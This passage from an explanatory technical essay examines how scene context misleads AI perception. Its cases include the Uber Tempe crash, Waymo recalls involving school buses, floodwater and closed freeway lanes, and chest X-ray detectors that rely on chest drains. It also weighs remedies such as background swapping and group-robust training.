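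The braking limits also left the software little time. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase faster than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car traveling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. At that speed, it covers 42 metres in a little over two seconds. Two seconds before impact, the software still had the woman labeled as a bicycle traveling along the next lane. Because of that wrong prediction, it was already too late to stop when the one-second delay began.

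Removing that delay alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognized the hazard, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes and the same maximum deceleration, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, but they show that the decision rule made the crash worse after the prediction had failed.

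The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The investigators also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Most of the contributing factors concerned Uber's safety management, and others were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight.

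The crash is also a poor example of a confident error. The log records no confidence scores, but the label changed at least six times in four seconds, which suggests that the software had low confidence in any one label. When the label of a large object near a car's path keeps changing, that is a reason to slow down, whatever the object is. Instead, the software started over with each new label. Its "other" category, meant for objects that fit no other category, offered little protection because the software treated unknown objects as if they would not move.

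### School buses and floodwater

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filing. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update, because the company owns all the cars. The filings describe the cause in a few sentences and include no sensor logs, so readers can learn less from them than from the Tempe records. They also include only the event counts that Waymo chose to list.

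In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers all 3,067 driverless Waymo vehicles with software that could make them move off too early when they had stopped or were stopping for such a bus. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on to clear the path.

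The cars had already responded to the bus, so a contextual prior that kept the software from detecting it cannot explain this behavior. The software made a wrong prediction about the bus and then prioritized the wrong goal. Waymo changed the decision rule so that the software no longer ranks "don't obstruct" above "stay stopped". A prior may have contributed to the wrong prediction. For example, the software may have expected the stopped bus to pull away soon, as buses in ordinary traffic do. The filing contains no explanation of how the predictions went wrong.

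Later events suggest the explanation was incomplete. Waymo counted 12 police citations related to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on November 17. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes that school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those five could have happened before every car had the new software. But Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the total had reached 24 by January, with one violation only days earlier.

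In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and whether the company's update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to KSEV Radio's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). So at least one cause other than the August 2025 change may remain. A letter from NHTSA describes the incident that prompted its original investigation, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street on a school bus's right and passed in front of the bus. American school buses have their stop arm on the left, so the car may have had a poor view of the arm. Weak object evidence could explain that case, though the bus's lights were also flashing.

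The flood recall gives even less support to the idea that context hid the hazard. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on.

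The defect affects "higher speed roadways", so the type of road evidently mattered. It could matter even if the software considered deep water no less likely on fast roads, because a car that stops there may be hit from behind, and a sensible decision rule takes this into account. Suppose that entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily on a quiet street, and that stopping unnecessarily on a fast road is 20 times as bad. The car should stop on the quiet street if the probability of deep water exceeds about 0.1%, but on the fast road only if it exceeds about 2%. Context can change how much harm a decision would do as well as how likely a hazard is. A rule that overestimated the harm of stopping would explain the San Antonio event, as would a poor estimate of the water's depth.

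Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This would prevent the problem under either explanation, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Closed lanes are better candidates for context errors. A freeway lane is open nearly all the time, and the road surface and surrounding traffic may look much the same when it is closed. The only evidence that the lane is closed may be a sign and a row of cones.

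Waymo's filing on construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events. In six events in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19, cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the Bay Area cars had either wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

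Press accounts simplified the recall filing. Gizmodo counted five cars in Phoenix, whereas the filing lists six events. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens with the failure to recognize closures and leaves out the wrong priorities. That omission matters because a car that recognizes a closure but enters it to avoid something else has a decision problem, which weakening its prior for open lanes would not fix.

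The Phoenix events could be due to expectations set by the scene, but they could also be due to weak visual evidence of the signs themselves. A sign may be small, badly lit or at an awkward angle, and a network may have trained on too few closed ramps to recognize one reliably. Waymo could tell these explanations apart by checking whether its system correctly detected the same signs in a place where closures are common. The filing doesn't include this comparison.

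To fix these faults, Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. Information about a planned closure can correct a prior much as local data on pedestrian crossings can. If a ramp is closed on one night in 10,000, the average prior odds of a closure are about 1 to 10,000, but on the night of a scheduled closure the ramp is almost certainly closed, whether or not a camera can read the sign.

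Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a point where the lanes were merging. This is only his impression, but it fits a car with conflicting goals better than one with high confidence that the lane was open.

All affected cars had the new software by June 29, yet the problem returned in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the new recall documents, eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall's description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. On November 6, Waymo released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the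 last three events happened three days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. When it filed the recall on November 19, it was still working on a remedy.

These events were more clustered than human errors usually are. Five happened in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three more on November 9. Human drivers differ in eyesight, experience and habits, so a confusing sign will fool some and not others. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a rare scene that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, and can cause a series of failures before anyone intervenes.

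### Police officers and interrupted signals

One of the incidents behind the California ban involved a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The Waymo had presumably detected the police car, since it was maneuvering around it, but it apparently did not recognize the weaving as an order to stay behind.

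This failure looks most like a case of having no category for the event. A contextual prior could have contributed, because a slow vehicle on a freeway is usually something to overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a rolling roadblock for the first time without knowing what it was. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police car swerving with its lights on was obviously a signal not to pass. One driver's recollection is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a person without the right category can still respond safely.

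The second November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the update for this problem on November 6.

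The car had recognized the officer, so the collision does not show that context prevented recognition. It may still resemble Tempe if the software discarded the officer's signal as soon as it lost sight of the officer. The car would then have gone back to following the ordinary rules of the intersection. An officer who was there two seconds ago is almost certainly still there, and a system that kept this evidence would continue to wait. It is not known whether Waymo's software discarded the signal.

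Taken together, the cases give only limited support to the claim that context caused them:

| Event | What the car detected | What failed | Contextual prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | An object, 5.6 seconds before impact | Labels kept changing, movement history lost, crossing not predicted, braking delayed | Shown for the predicted path, possible for the label |
| School buses, 2025 recall | The bus | Car wrongly judged that it was in the way and moved off | Contradicted for seeing the bus, possible for predicting its movement |
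| School buses, after the remedy | Unknown | Unknown | Possible |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Car slowed but did not stop | Contradicted for detecting the water |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Unknown | Recognition of closure signs | Possible |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Unknown | Priorities, recognition or both | Possible |
| Closed lanes, October–November 2026 | Unknown | Recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | Possible |
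| Rolling roadblock, November 2026 | Probably the police car | Understanding what the police car was doing | Possible |
| Hand signals, November 2026 recall | The officer | Continuing to respond correctly when the officer was hidden | Contradicted for seeing the officer |

Tempe is the only case where public records show that assumptions about a place helped cause the failure. Engineers had written those assumptions into the software. "Possible" in the table usually means that the filing contains too little information to rule out that explanation.

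### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good by comparison. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

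Waymo's cars could achieve these results and still perform badly on rare events. Suppose some unusual scene occurs once every 10 million miles, so Waymo's cars met it 27 times in 270 million miles. Suppose also that over that distance, Waymo's cars had 180 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 1,000. If the cars crashed in all 27 of the unusual scenes, those crashes would already be included in the 180, and the reduction would still be 82%.

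Even if the cars handled all 27 of those scenes safely, their true failure rate could still be about 10%. A system with that rate would get through 27 independent encounters without a failure about 6% of the time. Waymo's encounters are probably less informative than independent ones, since many cars with the same software may meet the same closed ramp on the same night.

Crash statistics also exclude dangerous behavior that injures no one. Waymo reported no collisions from the premature starts near school buses or from the closed-lane events in the fall, so neither would have raised its injury crash rate. According to the letter from Austin ISD, one of the cars passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, so the outcome depended partly on where the student happened to be.

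The recall filings list failures but not how often the cars met a school bus or a closed lane and responded correctly. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often they do this before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those figures. Without the number of encounters for both groups, no one can calculate whether the cars do better or worse than people in these scenes.

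A crash near a school may also involve nothing unexpected. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Children are common near schools, so a strong contextual prior should have made the car more likely to detect one.

### Separating the scene from the object

To measure how context affects a driving system, researchers have to change the place and keep the hazard the same. The road-anomaly tests described earlier mostly do the reverse. They check whether a network flags an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road.

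Uber replayed the Tempe recordings with newer software, but someone with access could run a more direct test by replaying them with the original software after adding a crosswalk to its map. If the software then labeled the woman a "pedestrian", the location must have affected recognition. If the label kept changing but the software predicted that she would cross, the location had affected only the predicted path. If adding the crosswalk made no difference, the rule about crosswalks would matter less than the NTSB's account suggests, and the lost movement history would be the more likely cause.

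A simulator could extend this to closed lanes by showing a car the same cones and sign on a freeway and on a city street, with the same lighting, distance and speed. It could record when the car first recognizes the closure, how confident it is, and when it begins to slow down. If the car recognized the closure later on the freeway, that would point to the contextual prior or to interference from the background. If it recognized the closure equally early on both roads but slowed down later on the freeway, the decision rule would be at fault.

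## Medical images: when the dangerous case lacks its usual context

Medical imaging allows tests that road recall filings do not. Researchers can often identify the misleading cue, remove it from an image, or compare patients who differ mainly in that cue, and then measure errors for the patients at risk. The best-studied example is the collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the main sign may be a faint line at the edge of the lung. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* explains that some cases are mild, but in others breathing and circulation can fail without treatment. A common treatment is a *chest drain*, a tube that lets the air out and is usually easier to see on the X-ray than the collapse.

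A network trained on hospital X-rays can learn to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. This works for patients who have already been treated but fails for untreated patients, whom a detector most needs to find.

### The original finding

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a copy of CheXNet, a 2017 network, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

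The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random picture with the disease a higher score than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network is old, but newer models have the same weakness.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*. One label covers several groups of patients, and good results on the largest group hide bad results on a smaller one. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. A detector that finds 95% of those cases but only half of the cases without a drain still finds 86% overall.

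Such a detector could do harm even if a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that X-rays at their Munich hospital waited about an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. Software could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, but if it relied on drains, it would move treated patients forward and leave untreated ones waiting.

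### Whether the drain causes the errors

Patients without drains might have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, largely avoided this problem by examining only the smallest quarter of collapses. Simple classifiers trained on top of eight existing image models found 84–97% of the small collapses with a drain but only 44–58% of those without.

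The researchers also trained the models to outline the collapsed area. The outlines were poor in both groups: overlap scores were 0.08–0.23 with a drain and 0.07–0.28 without one, where 1 is a perfect match. The disease was no easier to locate in images with drains, so the drain is the most likely reason the classifiers did so much better on them. Only 138 of the small collapses had no drain, so the figures for individual models are uncertain, but all eight were much better at classifying images with drains.

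In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test by using an image generator to remove the collapsed lung from pictures while keeping the drain. Their detector was right about 93.3% of ordinary test pictures but only 17.9% of the 628 edited ones. In the other 82% or so, it reported a collapsed lung that was no longer there. A second detector, which had also learned to outline the disease and the drains, scored 93.7% and 81.7%, so flaws in the editing can't explain most of the first detector's errors. The ordinary test set contained only 16 pictures with a drain and no collapse, too few to affect the average much.

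Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, investigated whether networks make such errors confidently. They built training sets in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most other patients did not. One network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.23 where only one was present. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked healthy patients with drains as more likely to have a collapsed lung than sick patients without drains.

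Another of their classifiers overestimated the probability of disease for patients with drains and underestimated it for patients without. Kina and Petersen explain that ordinary training calibrates the predictions for each group to how common the disease was in that group. The drain therefore acts as a contextual prior, so the classifier starts from a low probability of disease when a patient doesn't have one. The researchers chose how strongly drains were associated with disease, so their figures show how badly a network can fail but don't measure how badly hospital systems do.

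### Replications and corrections

Rueckel and colleagues found the same weakness on 3,062 X-rays from their hospital. A detector trained only on public images had an AUC of 0.77 for patients with a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and 0.60 for those without a tube. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based medical models. All six were overconfident, and five did better when the patients with collapsed lungs had chest tubes. The sixth did no better than chance at detecting the condition in another set of X-rays.

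*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly much milder effect for classifiers built on MedCLIP, one of those six models. Their AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, the researchers seem to have compared sick patients with drains to healthy patients with drains, and likewise for those without. The drain can't help separate sick from healthy within either group, so the small gap doesn't show that the model ignores drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers examined five pictures by eye and found that three contained a drain the labels had missed.

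The original figures have problems too. If both of Oakden-Rayner's groups were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by group size. An overall AUC of 0.87 would then mean that about 59% of the collapsed lungs had drains, not the 80% reported. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found drains in only 43–50% of a different sample from the same collection.

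Software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) compared these labels with four sets from experts who reviewed the images. The software's labels agreed well with the expert set released alongside them, but at best moderately with the other three. Some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). In some of those images, the lung may have re-expanded, leaving the drain as the main visible clue. The exact size of the 2019 gap is therefore doubtful, though its direction is well supported.

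Neural networks can detect a collapsed lung when the X-ray shows no drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed on X-rays without drains, both with AUCs above 0.94. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, the combined judgment of radiology residents beat CheXNet at detecting collapsed lungs, but the comparison of patients with and without drains used a separate set of X-rays, so it doesn't show whether drains mislead doctors as well.

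### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Hospitals record a patient's sex but often not whether a drainage tube is visible in the X-ray, so a context error can look like a sex difference. Earlier studies had found that detectors of collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues grouped images by how a network represented them internally and examined the groups with the worst results. Those groups had an unusual share of patients with drains. From this and earlier work, the researchers suspected that the network was relying on drains.

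Their follow-up tests supported this. The network gave higher probabilities of disease to patients with drains, whether or not they had a collapsed lung. When the researchers balanced drains between men and women, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

An audit by sex alone would have found the gap but not its cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of audits that rely on recorded patient attributes.

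### How far a drain resembles a scene

A drain counts as scene context here because it is in the picture but is not the disease. However, it is a result of treatment, so its presence is evidence that a doctor has probably already diagnosed the collapsed lung. A freeway is much weaker evidence about whether a pedestrian is present. The absence of a drain doesn't prove that a patient is undiagnosed, since doctors sometimes observe a collapsed lung without draining it.

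Another experiment by Pérez-García and colleagues shows something closer to an ordinary background effect. They trained a COVID-19 detector on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so markings and framing could reveal which were positive. The detector was 99.1% accurate on similar X-rays, but only 5.5% accurate after the researchers edited out the signs of COVID-19. A detector trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same source scored 74.4% and 76.0%, respectively, on these two tests.

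### Misleading clinical text

Vision-language models can also take context from a patient's records. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether chest X-rays were abnormal. They used 1,000 cases, half of them normal. In one condition they kept the X-ray but replaced its text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In another they kept the text and replaced the X-ray, but still scored answers against the original diagnosis, which matched the text:

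| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text replaced | X-ray replaced | Text only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

The models followed the text almost completely. A reader who ignored the X-ray and was right 83% of the time with the correct text would be right about 17% of the time with the opposite text. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

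This doesn't prove that the models gave the text too much weight. Text that is right 83% of the time has odds of about 5 to 1 of being correct, while GPT-5's reading of the X-ray has odds of only 2 to 1. If errors in the text and errors in reading the X-ray are independent, a model should trust the text whenever the two conflict. The text may also have nearly stated the answer, because the labeling method extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The more basic fault is that the models read the images poorly. The study didn't compare them with clinicians, who might notice that a report belonged to someone else.

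Less relevant text had a much smaller effect on the strongest models' accuracy. The researchers added up to five invented earlier reports, such as ones for a knee X-ray and a brain scan, written to suggest the opposite result. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, but LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%.

### Unusual anatomy

Some expectations concern the body itself. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys were visible. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered them too:

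| | Right, typical | Right, rare variant | Gave the usual answer for a rare variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |

The typical and rare images came from different patients, so some of the gap may arise because the rare images were harder to interpret. The students' smaller drop suggests that difficulty explains only part of it. In another test, the researchers wrongly told the models to expect unusual anatomy. The models then failed on typical images, which is better evidence that expectations were influencing the answers.

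When "Unsure" was an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare variants. When asked whether anything in an image was atypical, models answered yes for most images of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the actual variant in only 34.1% of the rare cases it called atypical.

Errors in naming anatomy don't directly lead to bad treatment. In a small exploratory test of clinical decisions, three models did better on rare variants than on typical anatomy, apparently because they chose the cautious option whatever the image showed. Mayer and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on how the questions are worded. Like the chest-drain studies, this work used stored images and did not follow patients whose doctors relied on the models. These studies document the errors well in tests, but none reports a patient harmed by one.

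## What reduces these errors, and at what cost

The simplest way to prevent context errors is to hide the scene from the network, but this causes other errors. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, networks were about 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the original photographs. Ordinary scenes far outnumber misleading ones, so a network without context would probably make more mistakes overall.

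Removing scene context would reduce accuracy most for small objects. A pedestrian 100 metres away is about one degree of visual angle tall. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people were nearly five times as accurate at recognising objects of that size with the whole photograph as with a tight crop.

Adding human expectations can help a detector even when it already processes the whole image. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2016), in *Deep neural networks can be improved using human-derived contextual expectations*, showed 11 volunteers 650 scenes that contained no cars or people. The volunteers rated how likely a car or a person was to appear in each scene and drew a box where they would expect one. The researchers trained a model to predict these expectations from a blurred scene, then combined its predictions with the confidence scores of existing detectors. In the kinds of scenes the volunteers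 had rated, one detector's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.2% for cars and from 80.6% to 82.0% for people.

Part of the gain came from accepting weak matches in likely places. Without the expectations, the detector had missed 126 cars in these scenes and made only 8 false reports. The rest of the gain came from rejecting strong matches in unlikely places, which on a freeway could mean rejecting a real pedestrian. The test used ordinary photographs, in which such rejections are usually right, so it doesn't show that the method is safe for rare events.

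Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019) point out in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* that people often see highways without cars, whereas networks usually train on images that contain both the object and its setting. People can therefore learn what highways and cars look like separately. Several of the remedies below are meant to help networks learn objects and settings separately too.

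### Changing the training pictures

One approach breaks the link between objects and backgrounds in the training images. *ForAug* (2025) describes a method that cuts the labeled object out of each photograph and fills the hole with plausible scenery. During training, it pastes the object onto a background from its collection, varying the position and size. The label stays the same, so the new background no longer helps predict it.

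The earlier example of cows and camels shows how little swapping this may take. The scene agreed with the label in 95% of photographs, and the classifier read the animal's shape correctly 90% of the time. If a fraction f of the photographs get random backgrounds, the scene agrees with the label in

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f

of them. This falls below 90% once f exceeds about 11%, and from then on the classifier follows the shape when the two cues conflict. Its accuracy on misleading scenes jumps from zero to 90%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs drops from 95% to 90%. The loss would be smaller for a network that recognized shapes better.

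Swapping backgrounds at random may not be the most efficient choice. Bersch and colleagues found that most backgrounds reduced accuracy more as they became less related to the object, but a minority had the opposite effect. The interference came mainly from natural scenes, while settings such as rooms and streets more often helped. Training on misleading natural scenes might therefore teach a network more than a random mix would, although the study did not test this.

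Training a network on images with swapped backgrounds helps it recognize familiar objects in unfamiliar places. Varying the objects' position and size could also help it recognize objects that float or are too large. But the method only rearranges objects that already have labels, so it can't help a network recognize an elephant if its training images included none.

Simulation can supply new objects, such as Waymo's simulated lion and pedestrian in a T-rex costume, as well as new combinations. But simulating rare events frequently also changes the contextual prior. If pedestrians appear in 1 in 100 simulated freeway scenes but in 1 in 10,000 real ones, a network trained on the simulation will overestimate the odds of a pedestrian about a hundredfold. Engineers can correct this by dividing the network's odds by about 100, which keeps what it has learned about how pedestrians look at night.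 Any gain still has to carry over from computer graphics to real cameras, so the best test is a rare event that the simulation did not include.

### Weighting the worst group

Researchers can also keep the same pictures and change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a rare group of pictures has little influence on it. *Group-robust* training, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied to deep networks, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

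ordinary training: minimize the sum over groups of (share of group g × average loss in group g)

group-robust training: minimize the largest average loss in any group g

The cows and camels form two groups, one with fitting scenes (95% of photographs) and one with misleading scenes (5%):

| Classifier | Right, fitting scenes | Right, misleading scenes | Right overall | Loss, fitting scenes | Loss, misleading scenes | Average loss |
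|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses scene and shape | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| Uses shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training selects the classifier with the average loss of 0.12. Group-robust training selects the classifier that ignores the scene, because its loss on its worst group is 0.33, compared with 1.54 for the other classifier. This has the same effect as giving each photograph with a misleading scene 19 times the weight of one with a fitting scene.

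The standard test is Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training pictures show birds pasted over land or water. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that accuracy on rare combinations of bird and background was 60% with ordinary training and 83% with group-robust training. Group-robust training needed every training picture to be labeled for background as well as bird. When some background labels were missing, its accuracy fell to about 44%, worse than with ordinary training. A method designed for missing labels reached about 65%.

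A large network can also make the weighting ineffective by memorizing its training pictures. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) found that ordinary training gave perfect accuracy on every group of Waterbirds training pictures, but the network did badly on new pictures of water birds over land. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, reweighting has almost no effect. Group-robust training therefore also needs *regularization*, which limits how closely the network can fit individual pictures.

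This approach reduces errors only for the groups that someone thought to label. A network trained to handle water birds over land has not been trained on birds of the wrong size. Hospitals would face the same problem with chest drains, since their records often don't show which X-rays contain one.

### Fine-tuning on surprising photographs

Li and colleagues tried a remedy that needs far less data. They used the method behind their ORIC test to write 600 questions about other photographs, half about unlikely objects that were present and half about likely objects that were absent. They then used reinforcement learning to train the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on these questions.

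For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each with its reasoning. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely, in proportion to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

The paper describes this as rewarding correct reasoning, but the reward checks only the final answer and the format.

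The model's F1 score on ORIC rose by about three points, mainly because it made fewer false reports:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely present objects missed | 25.5% | 24.1% |
| Likely absent objects reported | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.98 |

False reports fell by a third, but misses fell by only about a twentieth. The higher d′ means that the model became better at telling present objects from absent ones, rather than just answering "no" more often. If the usual bell-curve assumption holds, developers could use that improvement to reduce misses instead. If they lowered the threshold for reporting an object until false reports returned to 15.3%, the trained model would miss about 17% of the unlikely objects.

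The training method may make confident misses hard to correct. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and correctly formatted, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The model learns most from questions it sometimes gets right. The study did not test whether this explains the small drop in misses.

The gains carried over to some other tasks. On AMBER, which asks about objects, their attributes and their relations, F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and unusual figures, it rose only from 69.4 to 69.8. Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They did not report results for a version trained on 600 ordinary questions in that comparison, so practice with yes-or-no questions could account for some of the improvement.

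### Separate streams for object and scene

A network can also process the object separately, so that the scene is less likely to alter the evidence about it. The CATNet model of Zhang and colleagues does this by taking an enlarged crop of the object as input alongside the whole photograph. But it was still much less accurate when the scene didn't fit the object than when it was given little more than the crop.

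Bomatter and colleagues gave their CRTNet a way to rely less on the scene. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together. A small additional network looks at the object and estimates a confidence p between 0 and 1 in the object-only prediction. The final answer is

final probability = p × (probability from object alone) + (1 − p) × (probability from object and scene)

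Suppose the object alone suggests a pedestrian with 80% probability, but the combined prediction from object and scene is only 5% because the scene is a freeway. If p, the weight on the object-only prediction, is 0.9, the final probability is 72.5%. If p is 0.3, it is 27.5%. The weakness is that p is likely to be low for a small, dark figure, so the scene would have the most influence when the object is hardest to see.

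On ordinary photographs, where context helps, CRTNet was far more accurate than the crop-only DenseNet, which ignores the scene. The two were about equally accurate on objects in unfitting scenes. But CRTNet was still 16 points less accurate when shown a misleading scene than when shown only the rectangle around the object, a loss that perfect weighting would have avoided.

The researchers trained CRTNet only on ordinary photographs, so the floating and enlarged objects in their tests were new to it. It still lost accuracy on them, but it consistently outperformed a version without the confidence weighting. CRTNet requires someone to mark the object's location first. In a car, another program would have to find a pedestrian before CRTNet could identify them.

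### A second look without the scene

Cropping can also be used to check an existing model. Vo and colleagues more than doubled five models' accuracy on altered pictures by removing the background, but the models were still wrong most of the time. Cropping can even make a model's answer worse, as when CLIP called the cropped car a plug.

A system could give a warning when the crop and the whole picture suggest different answers, instead of trusting the crop. In the example of cows and camels, the shape and the scene point to different animals in 14% of photographs, which include 90% of the errors made by the classifier that uses both cues. About two-thirds of the warnings would be false, though, because the scene was right and the shape was misread. The system would also have to process each object twice.

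This method needs no training on a particular violation, so it should work for any out-of-place object that is clear enough to recognize alone. It doesn't help with objects of the wrong size, since an enlarged crop removes information about size. It also can't recover an object that was missed in the first look.

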